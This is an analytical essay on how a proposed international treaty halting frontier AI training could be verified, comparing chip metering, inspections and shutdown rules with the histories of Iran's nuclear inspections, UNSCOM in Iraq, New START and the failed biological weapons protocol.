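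The military hall has 625 servers, 25 in each room. Its chips work in 313 groups of at most 16, with slow cables between groups. A meter on each group's outside link shows a green light if traffic has stayed below an agreed limit since the last visit, and a red one otherwise. Inspectors see only the light, not the traffic or its volume. A group of 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own, so a green light on every link would rule out a run that reached that total sooner, provided that no cable bypasses the meters.

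Inspectors look for such cables in five rooms they choose at random. If somebody has bypassed the meters in one room, inspectors have a 20 percent chance of choosing that room on a single visit and a 59 percent chance of choosing it at least once in four visits, if they make a new random choice each time. The 200 chips in that room would need 58 days for a prohibited run. If the bypass connects five rooms, the run takes 12 days, but a single visit has a 71 percent chance of including at least one of them. Random choice therefore protects some of the military's secrets while making inspectors more likely to detect a larger violation than a smaller one.

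The host will worry that a meter supplied by foreigners contains a hidden recorder, and inspectors will worry that a meter supplied by the host always reports compliance. One solution is for the agency to supply more meters than it needs, built to a design that both sides have approved. The host picks some at random and dismantles them. If one meter in 20 contained a recorder, opening 59 would give the host a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors then install and seal the rest, which stay in the building permanently so that nobody can carry out what they have recorded. Inspectors can later open a few in the host's presence to check for tampering.

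A red light would not prove a violation. If each of the 313 meters had a 1 percent chance of turning red by mistake between visits, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 96 percent. Nobody could repeat the measurement, because the traffic would be gone. With two independent meters on each link, the chance that both would be wrong on at least one link falls to about 3 percent.

The host would then have to explain any remaining red light. It might say that the group was running a weather simulation, and repeat the job while inspectors watched the meter. It could also lift part of a cover or let one inspector into the room alone. In the meantime, the group's 16 chips, out of the military's 5,000, would stay off. If the host had no convincing explanation by a fixed deadline, the matter would go to the Executive Council, and the group would remain off.

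### Military and intelligence sites in the MIRI draft

The technical body in the MIRI draft is supposed to consider both how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security when deciding where to rely on automated checks instead of physical access. Scher and colleagues consider it necessary to verify what military and intelligence computers do, even if the agencies that own them object. They also acknowledge that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if governments see the rules as unfair.

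The draft does not define a sensitive site or limit how many a state may have. A government could put its best chips on an army base, or have the military take over a commercial data center. Scher and colleagues suggest stricter monitoring for large data centers that previously trained frontier models, but the military would be entitled to ask for less access to one it had taken over.

A numerical limit would not close this loophole. If sensitive sites held just 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, those 202,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in under an hour and a half. To stop exempt chips from completing one in the 90 days between visits, a treaty would have to limit each state to about 129 of them. A treaty would do better to let sensitive sites choose a different method of checking, as in the military hall above, but require the same level of assurance.

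The rule that chips must be switched off when the technical body lacks assurance may not work against the strongest states. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so either could probably keep its own military chips running. Other governments would have no veto to protect theirs.

Secrets also need protection after the inspectors leave. When states negotiated the Additional Protocol, Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality. That annex is as binding as the convention's main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The protocol requires the IAEA to have rules for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment that protect it, and procedures for dealing with leaks. The IAEA's Board must approve and periodically review these measures.

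The MIRI draft is less consistent. After a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass on to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement, yet the council's two initial members, the United States and China, also receive all the technical body's information unfiltered. The safest way to keep a secret from them is to keep inspectors from recording it. The meters in the military hall do this, because inspectors can report only the color of a light.

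### The trade-off between transparency and security

These difficulties help explain why arms control is rare in general. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, summarizes the explanation given by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Each side needs to see enough to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to one side and is safe enough for the other. The problem is worst where states cannot monitor each other from outside and where forbidden and permitted work take place in the same building.

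Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difficulty of controlling a technology depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones, and on how widely the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and comparatively easy to recognize, so inspectors need to see little else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. War on the Rocks cites this as one of several reasons why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate.

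AI chips fall between these cases. A large cluster is easy to recognize, but outsiders cannot easily tell what it is computing, and civilian and military users may share it. A treaty can limit this sharing, and the MIRI draft already asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. If the military also moved out of commercial data centers, inspectors could search those sites with much less risk to military secrets. The remaining military sites would still need meters, and governments would have to pay for the extra buildings.

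A War on the Rocks article argues that monitoring should also have "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance is technically separate from all other information and the host can check what inspectors collect, keep and disclose. A promise to ignore other information is not enough, because the host can't check what an inspector remembers after reading its training code, as it could check a meter. The article says it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of large AI clusters can meet this standard against a hostile state.

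Optimists reply that technology can let states verify more while intruding less. Satellites and remote sensors already let some inspectors work without entering sensitive buildings. Future chips might use cryptography to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the method. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal versions of these mechanisms, which would have to resist a capable state that feared the consequences of getting caught. Less secure but possibly workable versions might take only months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate, but they hope engineers could add the mechanisms to existing chips within one or two years if the agency was already tracking those chips.

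War on the Rocks calls this optimism true but "only half of the ledger", because better analysis also extracts more information from data that looks harmless. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Governments also have to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems.

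The strength of this objection depends on what the instrument reports. If it reports every hour whether a military hall is busy, it will produce 2,160 reports in 90 days, and a sudden run of busy hours might reveal an operation. But if it reports whether traffic has exceeded the treaty's limit, the reports from a compliant hall are always the same, whatever the hall is doing, and a rival learns almost nothing from storing them. Hourly reports would also help because inspectors see the lights in the military hall only once a quarter, while its chips could finish a prohibited run in 56 hours if someone bypassed the limits. The host would still need assurance that nobody had hidden other data in the messages, so it should be able to read each one before sending it.

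Cryptographic and hardware methods are therefore most promising for simple questions, such as whether chips are off or whether a run has passed a certain size. The AI Technique Whitelist is much harder to enforce, because someone has to establish which training methods a company used, and the company may want to hide exactly those methods. A chip could prove that it ran a particular program without revealing the program, but someone both sides trust would still have to read the code beforehand and decide whether it used only approved techniques.

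## Delay, refusal and withdrawal of access: the case of Iran

Inspectors can use their powers only while the host country lets them in. In 2015 Iran agreed to give inspectors some of the most intrusive access in arms control history, and in 2021 it began to withdraw that access. By the end of 2026, the IAEA could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant and did not know where Iran's most dangerous nuclear material was.

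### The 24-day procedure

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal of July 2015, limited Iran's nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Its eight participants were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Annex I contained a procedure for cases where the IAEA suspected nuclear activity at a place Iran had not declared.

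The IAEA first had to tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation, with no deadline for the answer. If the explanation did not resolve them, the IAEA could request access in writing. The two sides then had up to 14 days to agree on a visit or another solution. If they failed, a Joint Commission of all eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to comply.

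A decision needed five of the eight votes, so the United States, the three European countries and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. No member had a veto like those in the MIRI draft's council. After the United States left the deal, the three European countries and the European Union had only four of the five votes they needed.

If Iran ignored the commission's decision, another participant could start a formal dispute, which allowed up to 35 days of talks, and then take it to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Under this mechanism, known as snapback, no permanent member could use its veto to block the sanctions, because vetoing that vote would bring them back. It could take 89 days to get from the first request for access to the return of sanctions, or longer if the participants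 agreed to extend the talks.

The 24 days limited how long Iran could argue about access to an undeclared site. Critics of the deal often described them as the notice that inspectors had to give before visiting any Iranian nuclear site, but the IAEA could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day. Instruments at Natanz continuously measured how far Iran was enriching uranium, and cameras and seals covered stored centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which usually requires 24 hours' or two hours' notice but on its own doesn't limit how long a state can argue about access.

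### Could Iran have hidden the evidence in 24 days?

Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary who negotiated the deal's technical terms, argued that Iran could not hide work with uranium in 24 days because tiny particles survive cleaning. Supporters of the deal pointed to Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there for about six months and renovated the building, but the samples they eventually took still contained enriched uranium. The United States could also watch a suspected building by satellite during a dispute, so Iran would risk being seen if it removed large equipment.

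Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, agreed that Iran could not erase a large plant in three weeks. He was more worried about small operations, such as making uranium parts for a weapon. Iran demolished the buildings at Lavisan-Shian, another site in Tehran, before inspectors came in 2004, and the inspectors' samples showed no nuclear material. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had worked with undeclared uranium metal there. Some weapons research, such as simulating a warhead on a computer, doesn't involve uranium.

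Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary at the time, argued that inspectors could still detect uranium particles after the delay of up to 24 days that the Iran nuclear deal allowed. His argument is strong for enrichment plants, but computing leaves no such particles. In 24 days, two pairs of workers could remove all 1,250 servers from a suspected site with 10,000 H100s.

In practice, Iran delayed much longer than 24 days. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit the sites now known as Varamin and Marivan, and Iran did not agree until late August. The IAEA made its request under the Additional Protocol and did not start the 24-day procedure. Its inspectors still found uranium particles at both sites, so the delay did less damage than it would have at a data center.

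### How the IAEA lost access

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Inspections continued, and when Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, the IAEA could still report how much uranium it was enriching and to what level.

Iran made its first large cut to the IAEA's access in February 2021, under a law its parliament had passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified. It had applied the protocol provisionally once before, from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In 2021 Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, which requires states to submit the design of a nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The older version requires the design only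 about 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA could no longer give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities, or say how many centrifuges the country was making.

Under a temporary arrangement meant to limit the damage, Iran let certain cameras keep running but kept the recordings, which it promised to hand over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The IAEA therefore knew the cameras were recording but could not see the footage. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one camera, and inspectors never received its memory card.

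The arrangement also gave Iran bargaining power. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports that Western governments dropped a planned rebuke at the IAEA's Board in September 2021 after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring. That November, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, held further talks in Tehran on the outstanding disputes. He called the talks "inconclusive" in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

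In June 2022 the IAEA's Board rebuked Iran, which responded by removing 27 cameras. Iran let the IAEA reinstall some of them in 2023, but there was no footage from the months when they were gone. The IAEA concluded that it could never fully determine how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made.

In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors, about a third of the IAEA's most experienced core group for the country. Safeguards agreements let states reject individual inspectors, so Iran could do this without openly refusing an inspection. The IAEA could still measure declared uranium, but it had lost some of the people best able to notice something unusual.

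### The strikes of 2025 and the Cairo agreement

On June 12, 2025, the Board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). The IAEA has still not inspected the plant and does not know exactly where it is. Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to submit the plant's design much earlier.

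The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

The IAEA estimates that when the war began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. After the strikes, the IAEA could no longer say how much uranium Iran had or where it was.

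Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on September 9 on how inspections would resume. It covered every declared facility and required Iran to report on the bombed sites and the material in them, Grossi said in World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, in August, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. The three countries had little time left to use snapback, because the UN resolution behind the JCPOA was due to end ten years after the deal's adoption, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

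Iran then announced that the Cairo agreement was void. It had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to an IAEA report cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally ended the agreement on November 20, the day the Board again demanded information about the uranium.

By January 2026, Iran had let inspectors return to all 13 declared facilities that the strikes had missed, according to JNS's *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff over enriched uranium cannot go on indefinitely*. But they had not seen the three main bombed sites or checked the highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA is supposed to verify every month.

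### The position in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In June, President Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspectors to return. But Trump declared the memorandum dead on July 8, and inspectors were still limited to Bushehr, according to a condensed text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

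In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council despite objections from China and Russia (Savage Minds, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Grossi said the next day that the IAEA was losing its "institutional memory" of the program (Jornal do Comércio, *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã*, 2026). In October he asked the Security Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

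The IAEA said in its November 13 report that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. This means that the agency can neither confirm nor rule out that Iran has built a weapon or moved the uranium to a secret plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* quotes the report's call for "incremental steps" toward normal inspections.

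Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA Board meeting on November 19 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

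Access to the Bushehr power plant reveals little about the missing uranium because the plant's fuel is much less enriched. Similarly, a government under a halt treaty could open its commercial data centers to inspectors and close its military ones, and the agency might still report many visits.

Iran says it is protecting itself from further attacks. One of its deputy foreign ministers claimed that requests to see the damaged sites were probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Grossi answers that technical steps toward inspections need not wait for a political settlement. Iran's argument does not explain why it blocked access to centrifuge workshops in 2021, but after two bombing campaigns its fear that inspection results could help an attacker is reasonable.

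The same fear could arise under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues want states to concentrate their chips in fewer places, partly so that the chips would be easier to disable if a state persisted in violating the agreement. A government that expected an attack would not want foreign inspectors to record which computer halls were still working.

### Why inspectors cannot fully repair a gap

A material balance works only with continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that seals, cameras and visits maintain. If inspectors miss some arrivals or removals, they can still count what the host shows them, but they no longer know what the total should be. Suppose inspectors return to Iran and find 397 of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The other 44 kilograms might be under rubble or in a secret store. That would be about one bomb's worth, since the IAEA's benchmarks suggest that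 the full 440.9 kilograms could yield up to ten bombs after further enrichment.

Satellite images can narrow down where Iran's highly enriched uranium is, but they cannot confirm it. An image from June 9, 2025, shows a truck with 18 blue containers entering a tunnel at Isfahan. WSOC-TV's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* reports that Grossi used such evidence for his "best estimate" that most of the uranium was still there. The IAEA has since seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, but it cannot tell what the vehicles carried.

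Iran's uranium is still easier to account for than its centrifuges. If the uranium containers are intact, inspectors can check their seals and measure the contents. But inspectors do not know how many centrifuges left Iran's workshops after February 2021. If Iran showed them 5,000, they could count every one and still not know whether there were 1,000 more somewhere else.

### A data center after a month without monitoring

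Suppose a government bars inspectors from the declared data center with 100,000 H100s for 30 days, disconnects the agency's cameras and meters, and then lets the inspectors back in. The table shows what they could learn.

| Subject | From the day inspectors return | About the missing month |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They can count them again | Intact seals show which racks stayed closed; other chips may have left and come back |
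| Wiring | They can follow the cables again | Almost nothing, because technicians could have installed faster cables and removed them |
| Electricity | They can reconnect the meters | A limit on total computing, if the electricity company's records are reliable |
| Work done | They can restart logs and sample re-runs | Only the operator's own account, which it had time to rewrite |
| Trained models | They can test the copies they receive | Nothing reliable about copies that left the building |

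At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the site could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that month, enough for about 260 prohibited training runs. Recounting the chips would not reveal any of these runs. The trained models could leave the site, as centrifuges left Iran's workshops, but the operator can copy a model and keep the original.

Re-running jobs from the operator's log would help less than usual, because the agency would hold no hashes from the missing month. The operator could write a new log in which permitted jobs took slightly longer, to account for the time spent on secret training. One prohibited run would need only about 0.4 percent of the site's chip time that month.

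Electricity records are the best evidence, but they can rule out a violation only if the site was almost off. At the assumed efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 30 days would draw an average of only 0.4 megawatts, so the records can rule out such a run only if the whole site averaged less than that.

Iran's temporary arrangement with the IAEA suggests a useful fallback for short disputes. A treaty could require cameras, meters and logging devices to keep recording inside sealed boxes while inspectors are excluded. If the seals were intact afterwards, inspectors could recover much of the record for the period they missed. They would need independent copies at several points in the building, because a single copy can easily be lost, as the memory card at Karaj was. Even complete recordings would arrive too late to stop a training run, and a government determined to hide a run would switch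 the devices off.

### The MIRI draft's power-off rule

Under the MIRI draft, hardware that the technical body cannot verify "must be powered off" and kept off under observation. This rule is sensible when a cooperative state's monitoring equipment has failed.

The rule is much weaker against a state that has just expelled the inspectors. The technical body can order the chips shut down, but only people inside the country can do it, and their government may have told them not to. Outside observers could probably tell from heat and power lines whether a 100-megawatt data center was mostly idle. They could easily miss 1,000 chips running in one hall, which could complete a prohibited run in less than 12 days. War could also force inspectors to leave without the host expelling them, as when the IAEA withdrew its staff from Iran.

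The draft also permits devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. The council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could use this power together against a third country, but neither could use it against the other without that country's consent. The devices would need to resist tampering and work after the host had disconnected the chips from outside networks.

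It is unclear whether the American and Chinese vetoes apply to the power-off rule, because each country can veto the technical body's "decisions", but the rule takes effect when the body "assesses" that assurance is insufficient. Drafters should state that neither country can veto such an assessment.

Economic pressure would probably be too slow. The draft presumes that parties will not sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, but an embargo would not disable the chips a country already has. If 5 percent of the country's 100,000 chips failed each year, 95,000 would still work a year later.

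Referral to another body can be slow too. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 but took nearly 15 months to refer the case to the Security Council, long enough for as few as 26 H100s to complete a prohibited run. Iran's earlier case took longer, about four years from the first findings to the referral of February 2006, according to *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt, 2008). Pierre Goldschmidt, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department, blames defiance like Iran's partly on a state's hope that a permanent member of the Security Council will block effective sanctions.

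Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council agree in advance on the consequences of noncompliance. If the IAEA found a state in noncompliance and asked for wider rights of access to places, people and documents, the council would automatically grant them. A state that did not cooperate fully would have to suspend its sensitive nuclear work, and if it still refused, all other countries would have to suspend military cooperation with it. He thought such a rule would have brought Iran before the council in 2003, when it had no working enrichment plant at Natanz. The council has never adopted his proposal.

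Snapback tested a similar idea. The procedure worked, in that Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but it did not bring inspectors back, and Iran abandoned the Cairo agreement soon afterwards. Israel and the United States had already bombed the sites, so the episode does not show how a state would respond to automatic sanctions alone.

The draft's last resort is sabotage or a military strike. Scher and colleagues think others could probably shut down a data center without much collateral damage. A strike on a data center might also achieve more than strikes did in Iran, because a country may struggle to replace destroyed chips. However, it would not destroy copies of models already moved elsewhere, and inspectors might not get in afterwards to count the surviving chips. A strike on the United States or China would also mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

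A better design would make each chip stop unless it received a fresh electronic permit from the agency every two hours. The agency would stop issuing permits when inspectors lost access. At the assumed speed, 100,000 H100s need almost three hours for a prohibited run, so the chips would stop before finishing even a run that began when the last permit was issued. Nobody would have to order a shutdown or enter the building. However, the chips would have to resist forged permits and tampering, and an operator could still save a run's progress and resume it elsewhere. Washington and Beijing would also have to accept that a dispute over access, or a failure at the agency, could shut down computing at hospitals and banks within two hours.

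## Which inspection powers states have conceded

States have admitted foreign inspectors under four kinds of arrangement. Iran accepted wide inspection powers in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. The victors in a war imposed inspections on Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union opened missile sites to each other's inspectors. Most states have joined general treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, that open plants in many countries to the same international inspectorate.

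| Power | Who accepted it | Route | Was it used? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Most states, for nuclear material and chemicals; the United States and Russia, for missiles | General treaty; reciprocal | Yes, routinely | Nuclear and chemical declarations continue; the missile data exchange stopped in 2023 |
| Routine visits | Most states with nuclear or large chemical plants; the United States and Russia, at missile bases | General treaty; reciprocal | Yes, thousands of times | Civilian visits continue; missile visits stopped in 2020 |
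| Permanent presence | The United States and Russia, at missile plants and chemical weapons destruction plants | Reciprocal; general treaty | Yes, for 21 years at Votkinsk | Missile monitoring ended in 2009; destruction plants closed when their work was done |
| Records | Most states, for nuclear accounts; the United States and Russia, for missile telemetry | General treaty; reciprocal | Yes | Nuclear accounts remain open; telemetry exchanges stopped in 2023 |
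| Short notice | More than 140 states with an Additional Protocol; the United States and Russia, at listed missile sites | General treaty; reciprocal | Yes | The protocol continues in most states, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021 |
| Undeclared sites | 193 parties to the chemical treaty; Iran, under its 2015 deal | General treaty; traded for relief | Never under the chemical treaty; in Iran, in 2019 and 2020 | The chemical right still stands; Iran withdrew its consent in 2021 |
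| Entry without a right of refusal | Iraq | Imposed after defeat | Yes, in 1991–98 and 2002–03 | Inspectors left before American-led attacks both times |

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also cannot lawfully refuse a challenge inspection once it has passed the council. But unlike Iraq, which had to open everything, they may limit what inspectors see.

Multilateral treaties have lasted longest, and most of their inspections take place in civilian industry, where governments have fewer secrets to protect. Reciprocal inspections between two governments covered missiles and warheads, but they depended on relations between the two.

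### Iraq after 1991

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers and its nuclear weapons program, and it had 15 days to declare what it owned. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNSCOM could inspect any place it chose, declared or not. The embargo on Iraqi oil would stay in place until the council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

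Iraq began hiding equipment almost at once. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots while IAEA inspectors photographed trucks loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. The council responded in August with Resolution 707, which demanded immediate and unrestricted access to all areas, buildings, records and vehicles inspectors wished to see, and let them fly anywhere over the country. In October Resolution 715 added long-term monitoring of factories that could make banned weapons again, but Iraq refused to accept that resolution for two years.

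These texts gave Iraq no lawful ground for refusal, but it often refused anyway. In September 1991 its forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents about the nuclear weapons program. In July 1992 a team waited outside the agriculture ministry for 17 days and then left. When another team got in, it found nothing relevant. UNSCOM's only remedy was pressure from the Security Council, whose strongest members could threaten force.

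UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of about 690 tons of chemical warfare agents and uncovered a biological weapons program, largely through trade records. Inspectors had visited the main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, when Iraq presented it as a civilian factory. UNSCOM later learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to producing biological agents. It admitted to putting them in weapons only after a senior official defected the following month. The case supports using sales records to begin a search for undeclared chips.

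Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction, so it could not prove to UNSCOM that the weapons were gone. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting a chip as functional until the technical body has certified its destruction.

In late 1997 Iraq declared its presidential sites off limits. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise that opened eight sites with about a thousand buildings. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, under a commissioner whom Annan appointed. Visits began about a month later. At the sites outside Baghdad, inspectors found no documents or computers.

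Iraq ended its cooperation later that year. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Press reports soon revealed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its experts and continued to pay them. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were UN employees. The MIRI draft's American and Chinese inspectors would face the same suspicion as UNSCOM's experts, with better reason, because both countries' intelligence services would openly receive the inspectors' findings.

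Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when American forces were gathering for an invasion. Resolution 1441 had just given inspectors the strongest rights of any in the table. They could enter presidential sites on the same terms as other places, interview Iraqis without officials present, and freeze a site by stopping ground and air traffic. An agency that monitors AI compute would also need to stop network traffic, because someone could send a trained model out of a site over the network.

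UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq in 111 days, mostly without delay. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and destroyed about 70 of them, but it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq gave inspectors nearly everything they asked for, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. American search teams found no stockpiles either. Other governments therefore have reason to doubt that accepting inspections would protect them from an attack.

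Nobody could impose these powers on the United States or China. They might be imposed on a smaller country that both wanted to stop from training AI, but the two would have to agree on each step, which the Security Council's members often failed to do over Iraq.

### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each to inspect the other 18 times a year. Ten of these inspections were at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were at places such as storage depots and repair plants.

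Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country but named the base only after they had landed. Within an hour of learning which base they had chosen, the host had to stop moving missiles and launchers off it. At a missile base, officers told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

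Ten random choices a year can deter widespread cheating but not a few isolated violations, as with the canister openings at Votkinsk. A chip agency that could make only a few visits would have a similar problem. In a country with 100 declared data centers, 18 visits a year would reach fewer than one in five.

The two sides carried out 328 inspections. They paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia temporarily exempted all its sites from inspection under a clause for exceptional circumstances. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States, a claim the American government disputed.

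President Putin suspended the New START treaty in February 2023. He complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while the United States demanded to inspect them. Russia stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States stopped most of its own reports in return. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* notes that the treaty expired in February 2026. By then, almost six of its 15 years had passed without an inspection.

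Drafters of a halt treaty should be wary of the exemption clause, but they will need a similar one, for example to excuse a data center from inspection after a fire or during an epidemic. The treaty should limit how many sites a state can exempt at once and require chips at exempt sites to stay switched off until inspectors return.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate. In 1995 a group open to all its parties began negotiating a protocol to add one. The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001.

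States would have declared their biodefense programs, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organization would have visited randomly selected declared sites with about two weeks' notice, and the host would have had wide discretion over what the visitors saw. Parties could also have requested investigations of suspected violations.

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said amendments could not save it. The United States argued that the protocol would not detect cheating, because a state could hide an illegal program in an ordinary laboratory and equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. It also argued that visits would expose American biodefense work and drug companies' secrets. The other parties would not continue without the United States, and the negotiation collapsed that summer. In December, at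 a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

Both objections had some force. Random visits with two weeks' notice would have caught few violators, but supporters wanted them mainly to make false declarations riskier and to give investigators a starting point. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits throughout the talks. The US government also had its own programs to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly copied a Soviet biological bomblet and built a small germ plant from commercial equipment, both for defensive research. Other governments also disagreed with parts of the text. Russia wanted precise lists and quantities of banned agents, and several developing countries, including Iran, wanted an end to export controls on biological equipment.

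An earlier attempt at reciprocal visits had also failed. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. The visits began in 1993 and stopped the next year, largely because the three could not agree on access to military laboratories.

A halt treaty would meet similar objections, but it has an advantage over the biological protocol because inspectors can count chips. Counting bacteria isn't useful, since a small sample grows into a large stock within days. The American objection would therefore be weaker against counting hardware than against the MIRI draft's review of training code.

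### What the United States, Russia and China have accepted at home

A halt treaty would depend most on the United States and China. Russia has fewer AI chips, but it has been the other party to most reciprocal inspections.

| Access for foreign inspectors | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards at selected civilian sites | Since 1980 | Since 1985 | Since 1989 |
| Additional Protocol | Since 2009, with a national security exclusion | Since 2007, narrow in scope | Since 2002, without physical access |
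| Chemical industry visits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons destruction | Finished in 2023 | Finished in 2017 | Japanese weapons abandoned during the Second World War |
| Visits to missile sites | 1988 to 2020, with a short gap | 1988 to 2020, with a short gap | None |
| Resident monitors at missile plants | 1988 to 2001 | 1988 to 2009 | None |
| Challenge inspections under the chemical treaty | Accepted in 1997, though American law lets the president refuse | Accepted in 1997 | Accepted in 1997 |

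Under the chemical treaty, none of the three states can veto a challenge inspection on its own, so all three have accepted, on paper, a stronger rule for suspected sites than the one in the MIRI draft. The rule was easier for them to accept because it covers 193 states and bars the accuser's own nationals from the inspection team.

China has granted inspection access almost entirely to international organizations. The closest it has come to inspections by another government's military is a 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which limited forces within 100 kilometers of their common borders and let the parties check one another. China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons and argues that its arsenal is too small for it to join arms control talks on the same terms as the United States and Russia.

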